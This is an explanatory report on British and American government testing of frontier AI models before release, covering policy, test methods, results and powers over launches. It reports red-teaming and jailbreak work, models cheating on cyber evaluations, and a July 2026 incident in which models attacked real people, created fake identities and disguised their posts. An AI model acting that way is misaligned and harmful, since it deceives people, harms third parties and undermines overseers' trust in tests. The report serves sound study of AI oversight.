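# Government testing of advanced AI models before release: who supports it and what that support shows

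## The government testers and the three camps in AI safety

Pre-deployment testing means examining a new AI model before its developer releases it to customers or the public. Developers test their own models, and some pay outside firms to test them too. In policy debates the phrase usually means testing by a government, and those debates focus on two bodies. Britain founded the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023. The United States has a smaller centre in its Department of Commerce, which since the autumn of 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both depend on companies agreeing to hand over their models.

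AI safety is the field that tries to keep AI from causing serious harm. People in the field disagree about a great deal, including whether anyone should keep building more capable systems, but most of them favour government testing.

### Frontier models and their release

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. A general-purpose model can write software, summarise contracts and answer questions about chemistry, whereas older AI programs each did a single job. Familiar examples are the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Developers train a model by having a computer adjust an enormous number of numerical settings, called weights, until the model does well on vast quantities of text and practice tasks. Because nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand, developers find out what a new model can do by trying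 it, and they can miss things.

A company's own staff normally use a model before its release, and they can keep using it even if the public never sees it. Engineers add safeguards that make the model refuse or block dangerous requests, and then the company opens access. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so they can patch or withdraw a model if problems appear. Other developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Users can then remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies, so testing after release is too late to prevent anyone from getting the model.

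In *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government gave several reasons why a state should do some of this testing itself. Companies did most of the evaluation of the strongest models themselves, to no common standard, and outsiders could not verify the results. Some tests need very sensitive knowledge that only governments hold, because judging whether a model gives real help towards a weapon requires knowing what real help looks like. Ministers also argued that they could not write good rules for a technology they did not understand. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, repeated the first point in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), telling Parliament that the government "cannot rely solely on the companies" to assess the risks and that the institute had more than 100 technical specialists.

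Ministers can learn from a test even if it never changes a release. Whether it also constrains the companies depends on what happens after a bad result. The institute's founders described it as an early warning system. It would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe", or bear responsibility for release decisions.

### Bletchley, Seoul and the first American agreements

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, launched the institute at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. It replaced the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months learning to evaluate models. On the summit's second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, backed a joint position on testing. China had signed the summit's general declaration the day before but was not part of this group.

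The text, which the UK published as its chair's statement, is loosely worded. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants accepted that frontier models need rigorous assessment before and after deployment, and the governments recognised "their increasing role" in ensuring that outside evaluations happen. No company promised to hand over a particular model, to do it by a certain date, or to wait for the result. Sunak said the public would no longer have to rely on technology firms "marking their own homework". Bracknell News' *AI Safety Institute will make UK global hub, Rishi Sunak says* reported that the agreement was voluntary and that Sunak expected "binding requirements" to become necessary later.

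In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all welcomed the institute, which would test their products. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said governments' ability to measure and monitor AI models was critical to managing the risks. The institute could not delay any company's release, so the companies risked little by welcoming it.

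Companies made firmer promises at a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including most of the Bletchley group and one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. The commitments on government testing were weaker. Companies would assess their models before deployment and would consider outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, as appropriate. Each company set its own risk thresholds, and no outside body was responsible for deciding whether a company had crossed one. The EU and the ten countries from the Bletchley testing session also agreed in Seoul to work towards a network of testing institutes.

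After President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the United States set up its own AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, published by NIST on 29 August 2024, announced the institute's first two agreements with developers. Under memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic, the institute would receive major new models before and after their public release. It planned to work closely with its British partner and give the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. The agreements were more specific than anything in the Bletchley text, but they were still voluntary.

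### New names and new mandates

Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, Britain's first. On 14 February 2025 the UK government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change. That is hard to reconcile with the founding paper, which listed societal impacts, including biased outputs, as one of four areas for early testing, alongside dangerous capabilities, the strength of safeguards, and loss of human control over AI.

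Britain kept loss of control, the main worry of many people in AI safety, on its list of risks. A government statement of 24 February 2025 (reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2025) gave the renamed institute a critical role in dealing with risks that come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

The American change was larger. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), published on 3 June, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The new centre would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing, reach voluntary agreements with developers, and look for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess rival states'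 AI systems, track international competition, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation". Loss of control is not among its listed tasks.

Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities, not semantics*, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Later events support MacKenzie's view of the testing and Carvao's view of its purpose. The testing expanded, and in May 2026 NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had signed agreements and that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models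 that were still unreleased. But CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit Lutnick's directives.

In 2026 both bodies moved closer to the head of government. On 22 July the UK broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the AI Security Institute. Responsibility for the institute went to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), and the institute now describes itself as part of that department.

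In Washington the move has been less formal. In September President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some had still not done so by December. CAISI became CAISSI. Its tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, repeat Lutnick's 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". The centre's work before that autumn was done under the name CAISI.

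The centre is small and unsettled. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute receives. It had no permanent director, and two former officials said that the government had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had already reported a plan to transfer three of its senior people there. Critics fear that politics will influence the centre's findings, while others think that moving closer to the president could bring it more prominence and money. In August, Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. NIST is still taking comments on a CAISI draft about evaluation methods until February 2027.

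The British institute has more staff and money but less secure access to the models, because the companies it most depends on are American. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes how the White House reportedly asked developers in September 2026 to keep new models from UK AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. The institute regained access after 17 days. In his October statement, Narayan confirmed that its scientists were again evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

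### Three camps

The people who argue about these institutes divide, roughly, by what they want done about AI development itself.

Pause advocates want a halt to the development of more capable AI, usually by international agreement, until someone can show that it is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit, make this case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, and that humanity could fail to survive the first serious failure. The campaign group PauseAI organises protests calling for a halt.

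Conditional-scaling researchers accept further development if developers meet set safety conditions at each level of capability. "Scaling" means making models more capable by using more computing power and data. Many in this camp work at or with AI companies. The standard example of the approach is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In its first version, from September 2023, the company committed to hold back training or deployment whenever its safety measures lagged behind what its models could do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, helped develop the idea. The Seoul commitments follow the same pattern.

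National-lead advocates hold that safety depends on the United States or its allies staying ahead of rivals, above all China. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a comfortable American lead would allow time to solve safety problems at the most dangerous stage, while a close race would leave none. On this view, a pause that binds only one side makes everyone less safe.

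The labels are for convenience, and many people fit none of them neatly. Amodei runs the company that wrote the standard example of a conditional-scaling policy. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei urged democracies to secure a lead over autocracies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that in September 2026 Amodei called on governments to "pace the frontier", which sounds closer to the first camp than to the third. Paul Christiano, who became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024, defended responsible scaling policies in 2023 but maintained that a well-enforced global pause would reduce the risk further. Researchers who worry chiefly about discrimination or surveillance have no obvious place in any camp, and in February 2025 the British institute took bias off its list of concerns.

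Even if all three camps favour government testing, they would also want different things from the same alarming test result. A pause advocate would want it to stop the work. A conditional-scaling researcher would want the company to hold the model back until its safeguards were adequate, and a national-lead advocate would want to know how close China was to having the same capability.

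## What a government test consists of and what tests have found

In a government test, technical staff measure how well a model performs tasks that could contribute to serious harm and how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards. Testing takes a few days to several weeks. The developer then receives the findings, which officials can also use.

### How it differs from other checks

Developers have usually been testing a new model for a while before a government sees it. OpenAI, for example, evaluated the alignment of GPT-6 Astra, one of its main models of 2026, meaning whether it reliably acts as its makers intend. That evaluation could block even internal use. The company also retested the jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) that had worked in earlier rounds and checked that they no longer did. A developer knows how it trained the model and can postpone the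 launch if it finds something bad. But postponing costs it money, which is the usual argument for letting someone else test the model.

An outside audit removes part of that conflict of interest. Strictly speaking, an auditor checks whether a company has done what it promised, and can read documents and interview staff as well as test models. People also use "audit" loosely for capability tests by private firms, such as the cyber tests in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by the security company Irregular. Like a government tester, a private firm needs the developer's permission, but it normally lacks the state's secret knowledge of weapons and attackers.

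Neither UK AISI nor its American counterpart licenses AI systems the way a regulator licenses medicines. A drug company may not sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it, and the approval certifies that the medicine met a standard. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, said the science was too young for a test to certify any system as safe.

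After a model is released, developers monitor it for misuse, and government testers can test it again. UK AISI tests released models partly to have a baseline for comparison with new ones. The 2024 paper also listed changes that should prompt a new test, such as a developer connecting a released model to web search or letting customers train it further, or outsiders discovering a new way around its safeguards. Any of these can make a model more dangerous than it was when first tested.

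### Getting access to a model

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, so it works through partnerships. In December 2025 it announced a new research memorandum with Google DeepMind, and on 5 May 2026 it announced a collaboration with Microsoft on testing high-risk capabilities and safeguards.

CAISI announced its three new agreements on the same day, and NIST outlined the terms. Government staff can evaluate models before and after public release and do related research. Developers "frequently" provide versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from across government can take part, and the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies, gives CAISI regular feedback. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments, which presumably lets testers use information they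 could not put on a company's computers. The announcement sets no minimum period between handing over a model and releasing it, and the improvements expected of developers are voluntary.

If a model refuses to answer a question about nerve agents, a tester learns that the refusal works, but not whether the model could answer without its safeguards. If it could, anyone who later finds a jailbreak will get that answer. Testers therefore want a version without safeguards to measure the model's abilities, and the finished product to measure its protection. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has a similar arrangement for its cyber tests. According to its *Incident Report* of August 2026, it can, as a trusted partner, switch off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity.

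A model tested without safeguards differs from the version on sale. Its scores are evidence of what a determined attacker could do after defeating the safeguards, or what someone could do with stolen weights, but they are poor evidence of what an ordinary customer could do.

### Choosing models and risks

UK AISI focuses on models likely to match or beat the best existing ones. In its first year it judged this partly by how much computing power a developer had used in training. Its staff admitted in the 2024 paper that this method could miss other dangerous systems.

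Testers then need a risk model, which is an account of how a particular ability could lead to harm. If the worry is that an untrained person could use an AI model to prepare a biological attack, the test questions should read like a beginner's. The AI Security Institute suggested taking them from recorded conversations between beginners and AI systems. Tests for cyber-attacks have to cover many kinds of hacking, because the institute found that a model could be weak in one and strong in another. Some abilities are too dangerous to test directly, so testers use a safer substitute and ask specialists whether success at it indicates the dangerous ability.

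Ideally, testers would also decide in advance which score counts as dangerous. In 2024, UK AISI described this as a long-term aim, with a set of tests for each threshold and specific precautions for any model that crossed it. Without such thresholds, a developer and a tester can look at the same score and reach opposite conclusions about what to do.

Time limits how much testing can be done. UK AISI's 2024 plan had three tiers. Automated tests across many areas would take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and a report. If they turned up something concerning, staff would spend another week or two on manual work. A large jump in ability would justify several weeks of work by specialists, possibly including experiments with human participants. The staff called this their ideal arrangement but acknowledged its main weakness, which is that if the quick tests miss a dangerous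 ability, the slower ones won't be run.

### Measuring what a model can do

A model's score depends a great deal on how hard the testers try, so they put much of their effort into elicitation. They can reword the instructions, adjust the model's settings, or train it further on similar tasks. They can also build a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools such as a web browser and lets it work through a problem in many steps. On SWE-bench, a public set of programming tasks, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate of the leading models by almost 40%, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

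Test results also depend on how much computing power the tester lets a model use. An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human direction. In 2026 the AI Security Institute found that raising the limit on an agent's computing power changes which tasks it can solve and how fast AI appears to be advancing. A tester with a small computing budget will tend to conclude that a model is safer than it is.

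Scores can also come out too high. If testers refine their methods on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the scores reflect those refinements, so UK AISI uses separate tasks for refinement and scoring. Models can also cheat, and in July 2026 the institute reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

The simplest tests are question sets. For the trends report, UK AISI wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of two subjects, chemistry and biology, covering experiment design, laboratory technique and general knowledge. Open-ended questions reveal more than multiple choice but are harder to mark. Specialists write a marking guide, a second AI model applies it, and human experts check the marking. UK AISI advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone, because these tests do not resemble how people really use a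 model. It treats the results as a sign of where to investigate further.

Agent tasks come closer to real use. In "capture the flag", a common format, the model proves that its attack worked by finding a piece of data hidden in a computer system. A cyber range is a larger test in which the model has to break into a simulated network step by step. One of UK AISI's ranges, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from the first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. The institute estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours.

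A score means little without a comparison to what people can do. UK AISI gives many of its tests to human experts and uses earlier models as the comparison for others. People with PhDs or equivalent experience averaged 48% on the chemistry questions and 38% on the biology questions, so a model that scores 50% in biology has done better than the average expert. Human uplift studies are better evidence about misuse because they measure how much the model adds, which matters most for misuse. Researchers give one group of people an AI model and another group only existing tools such as internet search, then compare how well they do at a task. These studies are slow and costly, and UK AISI does not consider them practical for every area of concern.

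### Attacking the safeguards and reporting back

To test safeguards, specialists spend hours trying to get the model to give help it should refuse, which the AI Security Institute calls red teaming. They sometimes follow the steps of a specific crime, or start from an open-ended goal such as making a lot of money and see how far the model will go. The results are vivid but hard to turn into a rate, because testers usually run each scenario only once. Automated attacks partly address this problem. In February 2026 the institute published Boundary Point Jailbreaking, a technique that automatically generates jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

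The testers then report to the developer. A voluntary test can change a product at this stage, because a developer that knows exactly which attack got through can try to block it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, drawing on a government annual report, say the institute's pre-deployment evaluations identified dozens of vulnerabilities.

Much less reaches the public. UK AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks to avoid helping attackers. Its trends report pooled results from many models and avoided comparing developers. In 2026 the institute published several cyber test results for named models, usually with enough detail to show how the test worked. Secrecy is one of the main complaints from researchers who otherwise support testing.

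### Findings from 2024 and 2025

UK AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024. That November, the British and American institutes published the first detailed public account of such a test, which they had run jointly on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October. According to Raconteur, a British business magazine, the model far outperformed the other models it was compared with in biological research, engineering and reasoning tasks, but UK AISI found several ways to jailbreak it.

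That model was strong for its time but would be weak now, so the test matters mainly as a precedent. The test took place before release, but the public heard about it afterwards, and Anthropic released the model on its own schedule. The testers acknowledged that their time and resources were limited, and that real users would probably find more ways past the safeguards. *Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, used these admissions to argue that Congress should formally authorise the US institute. It is hard to tell what, if anything, Anthropic changed in response to the test.

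The two institutes published a second joint test, of OpenAI's o1, in December 2024. According to Raconteur's summary, o1 posed cyber risks similar to those of the earlier model and had its own problems with reliability and with using tools.

The 2025 tests of ChatGPT Agent had a clearer effect on the product, though only after customers had started using it. ChatGPT Agent could operate a web browser and other software for its user, so an attacker who hijacked it could act in the user's name. OpenAI gave CAISI early access in July 2025, and the centre went on to test the released product. Its staff found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of feeding hostile instructions to the agent, producing an attack that worked about half the time. In September, OpenAI announced that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of learning about them. UK AISI published an account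 that month of its voluntary work with OpenAI and Anthropic on model security.

Individual tests are snapshots, and the *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 put two years of them together. It covered more than 30 models, and the staff usually ran each task ten times per model. The largest changes were these:

| Task | Earlier result | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks at apprentice level (under a year's experience) | Just over 10% solved (early 2024) | 50% solved |
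| Software tasks that take a person more than an hour | Under 5% solved (late 2023) | Over 40% solved |
| Length of cyber task that a model completes half the time | Under 10 minutes (early 2023) | Over an hour |
| Biology questions, compared with PhD holders | About 40% below (2022) | Up to 60% above |
| Tasks related to self-replication, a model copying itself to other computers | 5% solved (2023) | 60% solved |

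The best models were also up to 90% better than human experts at helping someone troubleshoot a laboratory experiment. In 2025 UK AISI tested the first model able to complete cyber tasks that normally require over ten years of experience. The length of cyber task that models could complete on their own was doubling roughly every eight months, and by 2026 the institute was reporting that the doubling had sped up.

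The self-replication tasks are simplified versions of what a model would really have to do, so a score of 60% does not mean that a model could spread across the internet. The staff also warned that they may generally underestimate how capable models are. The biology result is probably the most reliable, because it uses a fixed set of questions and a human baseline, though knowing the answers is still quite different from doing the work in a laboratory.

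Safeguards showed a more encouraging trend. For some kinds of malicious request, the UK's AI Security Institute found that an expert needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as to jailbreak another released six months earlier. But protection varied widely between models, and the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. Raconteur reports that in an earlier, larger exercise, the institute made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 anonymised models. The attempts produced more than 62,000 harmful behaviours and broke the safeguards of every model.

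The report mixes tests from before and after release, and it does not link them to decisions about particular products. Some of the improvement in safeguards may be due to government testers telling developers about weaknesses, but developers were also attacking their own models, and the pooled results cannot separate the two effects.

### Zero Energy, December 2026

The cyber results of 2026 are easier to follow because UK AISI named the models. In April it reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", a 32-step simulated attack on a network. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), the model took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks,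 which no model could complete before April 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to complete one of the institute's attack simulations.

"The Last Ones" was a small network with weak defences, so UK AISI built harder ones. It spent five months building the hardest, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. In earlier ranges, the builders had planted a weak path for a model to find. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports tests of whether a model could find its own way through a well-secured company network without a planted path.

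Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on the test, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that it finished but took far longer, at a median of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Besides applying known tools, the successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired tools of their own, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that he and his colleagues had expected the range to "hold for a lot longer".

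The conditions favoured the attacker. UK AISI had the models' cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reasonably concludes that the result shows a big jump in ability, but does not show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. A test by Irregular, a private firm, suggests some caution about the ability as well. On real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. It did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top category. Because GPT-6 Astra beat UK AISI's hardest network in every run it finished, that network can no longer measure how much stronger the next model is.

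UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. OpenAI launched the model in mid-November and rated its cyber ability "Critical" under the company's own safety framework. The institute published its results on 1 December and judged that they supported the rating. It is unclear how much the British test influenced OpenAI, but it did not stop the release. The most visible consequence was that the NCSC told organisations to reassess their defences immediately.

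### The July 2026 incident

Testing can itself do harm, as UK AISI learned in the summer of 2026. The institute was comparing an existing cyber range with a new one, using seven models in 122 runs. This was routine work on the tests themselves, not a pre-release check of a model. In 10 runs, a model went outside the exercise and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

The AI Security Institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reported that 9 of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected, about one in five. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier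 posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of resulting harm.

No model broke out of the secure environment. The testers had deliberately given the agents open internet access, partly so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. They had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because this had not seemed necessary with earlier models. In some runs, an error in the instructions also made the task appear unsolvable within the model's limits. But the model sometimes behaved the same way when its instructions were correct.

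The behaviour began on 25 July, and UK AISI noticed it on the 28th, when its general security monitoring picked up traffic to an anonymity network. Staff shut down the runs within an hour. They had no system for watching the evaluation as it happened.

UK AISI recreated the situation with simulated targets to investigate whether the model could be excused because it thought everything was part of the simulation. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker tendencies.

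Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to think that nothing is real. That seems right, because a model that readily persuades itself that its victims are fictional could do the same outside a test. The evidence is limited because the original incident involved few events under unusual conditions and the follow-up experiments used simulated targets. Only seven months earlier, the institute had concluded in its trends report that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously trying to copy themselves or underperform on tests. The July behaviour was different, but it was also spontaneous and involved deceiving people.

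The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. On 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume. It had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and reviewed its test design. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, whereas it was previously standard in cyber tests. AISI also undertook to search its past evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed, and planned an independent review by METR.

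The incident also led the AI Security Institute to publish on a wider range of subjects. In late September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software projects more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Two weeks later, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the institute warned that risks were emerging earlier, during development. A model that attacks third parties while trying to complete a task can do so from inside the company that made it, weeks or months before there is a release to test.

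## Whether a test can stop a release

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra within days of UK AISI's tests in November 2026. If the testers had found something much worse, they could have told OpenAI and ministers, and later the public, but neither they nor CAISI could have ordered the company to wait. Politicians use "testing" for arrangements that give governments very different amounts of power over a release.

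### Four degrees of power

The weakest power is access to the model before the public gets it. Officials learn what is coming and can point out weaknesses, but the developer sets the launch date and may release the model while the tests are still running.

A notice period requires the developer to hand over the model a fixed number of days before launch. Officials can use that time to finish their tests, warn banks and hospitals, and argue with the company, but when the period ends the company may release the model whatever the tests found.

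When a government publishes its test findings or a recommendation, the company can still ignore them, but its customers, insurers and investors, and the politicians who could pass a law, will know that it did.

A test is binding only if a bad result allows regulators to use a veto, a legal power to delay or forbid the release like the one medicines regulators hold. Without a veto, the test is advisory. A compulsory notice period does not change this, because the wait is the same for a harmless model as for a dangerous one.

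Any of these powers can rest on a company's promise or on a statute, and companies can withdraw promises. The main arrangements in force or under discussion compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Power over a release | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's partnerships with developers | Early look, with some findings published after release | Voluntary |
| CAISI's agreements with five developers | Early look | Voluntary |
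| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Notice period of up to 30 days, for models that are good at hacking | Voluntary |
| US Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (a bill) | Early look, with fines for companies that refuse | Would be law |
| EU AI Act | No government test before release, but a power to restrict or recall a model | Law |
| Closing the gaps listed by a UK Commons committee (November 2026) | Early look, evidence of safety before release, and a veto | Would be law |

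The British and American institutes have usually published their findings after a model's launch, too late to influence it.

### The American order of June 2026

CAISI's agreements gave the American government only an early look at models from five companies. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber raised concern in Washington about how quickly AI could find weaknesses in computer networks. President Trump responded on 2 June with Executive Order 14409. An executive order instructs federal agencies, but imposing new duties on private companies normally requires a statute.

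Trump had planned to sign a stronger version of the order two weeks earlier. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that the signing was postponed amid industry worries about overregulation. Under the earlier draft, the government would have asked for 90 days with each new model before its public release, compared with 30 in the signed order.

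Under the scheme, several agencies, including NIST and CISA, which protects civilian government networks, had 60 days to build a classified set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic spying service, then decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models". The government asks the developer of a covered model to hand it over for up to 30 days. After that, the developer may give it to "trusted partners", such as firms that run critical infrastructure, and later to everyone else.

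This is a weak notice period. A developer may decline to take part. The government asks for at most thirty days, so a developer that offers five seems to meet the terms. The order also expressly rules out licensing or preclearance (official approval before a launch), so even a terrible test result gives the government no right to object.

The cut from 90 days to 30 limits what testers can find. A month is enough for the automated and manual stages of UK AISI's 2024 plan, but it leaves little or no time for the specialists, whom testers would most want if a model looked alarming.

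The order is also limited to hacking. A model that gave a beginner real help with a pathogen but was mediocre at cyber-attacks would not be a covered frontier model, so the government could not use the order to ask for 30 days. CAISI's agreements are broader, but they set no minimum period.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the NSA director's role because the same person sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It also objects that nobody outside the agencies can catch a mistake, since the benchmark is secret. The federation wants federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to act as independent assessors. These centres already do cyber and AI work for the agencies, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on the developers' money. Officials with security clearance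 would still make the final decision.

The federation admits that an extra assessor would take time, and answers that the centres already have the staff and secure buildings. That addresses the cost, but not the difficulty of fitting another round of checks into a month.

The White House finished the testing framework by its deadline at the start of August, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The tests stayed voluntary, and an official said talks about next steps were under way.

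In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would make testing compulsory. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over materials such as code and model weights on request. A company that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would not give the government a veto, because a company that had taken part could still release its model after a bad result.

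### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6

Less than two weeks after Trump signed an order that contained no means of stopping a release, the administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that were already on sale.

On a Friday in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released days before. Export controls restrict which foreigners may receive American technology. According to *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*, a Financial Times story in The Irish Times, the directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. A person close to the company said that officials had not explained their concerns in any detail beforehand. Anthropic suspended both models for every user, including Americans, presumably because it could not quickly tell which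 users were foreign nationals.

The concern had come from Amazon, which has invested $13 billion in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a possible jailbreak that got Fable to reveal information about security weaknesses in software, and they told Anthropic first. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then discussed the matter with officials on the day of the directive, although his worries reportedly concerned frontier models in general.

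People close to the matter told the newspaper that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable and approved it for launch a few days before its release. The department then acted against the model anyway, using information from elsewhere and trade powers unrelated to CAISI's agreements. "Approved" may mean only that the testers raised no objection, since those agreements give the centre no power to approve releases.

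UK AISI also had access to both models before their release, and a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that only a handful of organisations had such access (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). British users still lost the models along with everyone else.

The administration had a reasonable case for acting after the launch. Testers with limited time miss things, and a government that learns of a serious flaw later needs some way to respond. But a possible jailbreak is a poor reason to single out one model, because UK AISI has found ways around the safeguards of every system it has tested. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University, said it was widely agreed that nobody could fully fix jailbreaks, and that officials should expect similar things of OpenAI's and Google's models, though the freeze did not cover OpenAI's.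 An American official said a patch could end the stand-off, but security experts expected a fix to take weeks and thought new jailbreaks might well follow.

Toner also thought export controls were the wrong tool, because they cut off allied governments when those governments should be using the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

The choice of company also raised suspicion. The Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the two were in court over the label. The administration called the freeze a national security measure unrelated to that dispute, but the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly cited it as proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company. The published facts do not show how much the dispute influenced the freeze.

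The Commerce Department must have lifted or narrowed its ban within weeks, because UK AISI, part of a foreign government, was running Mythos 5 in its cyber tests by 25 July.

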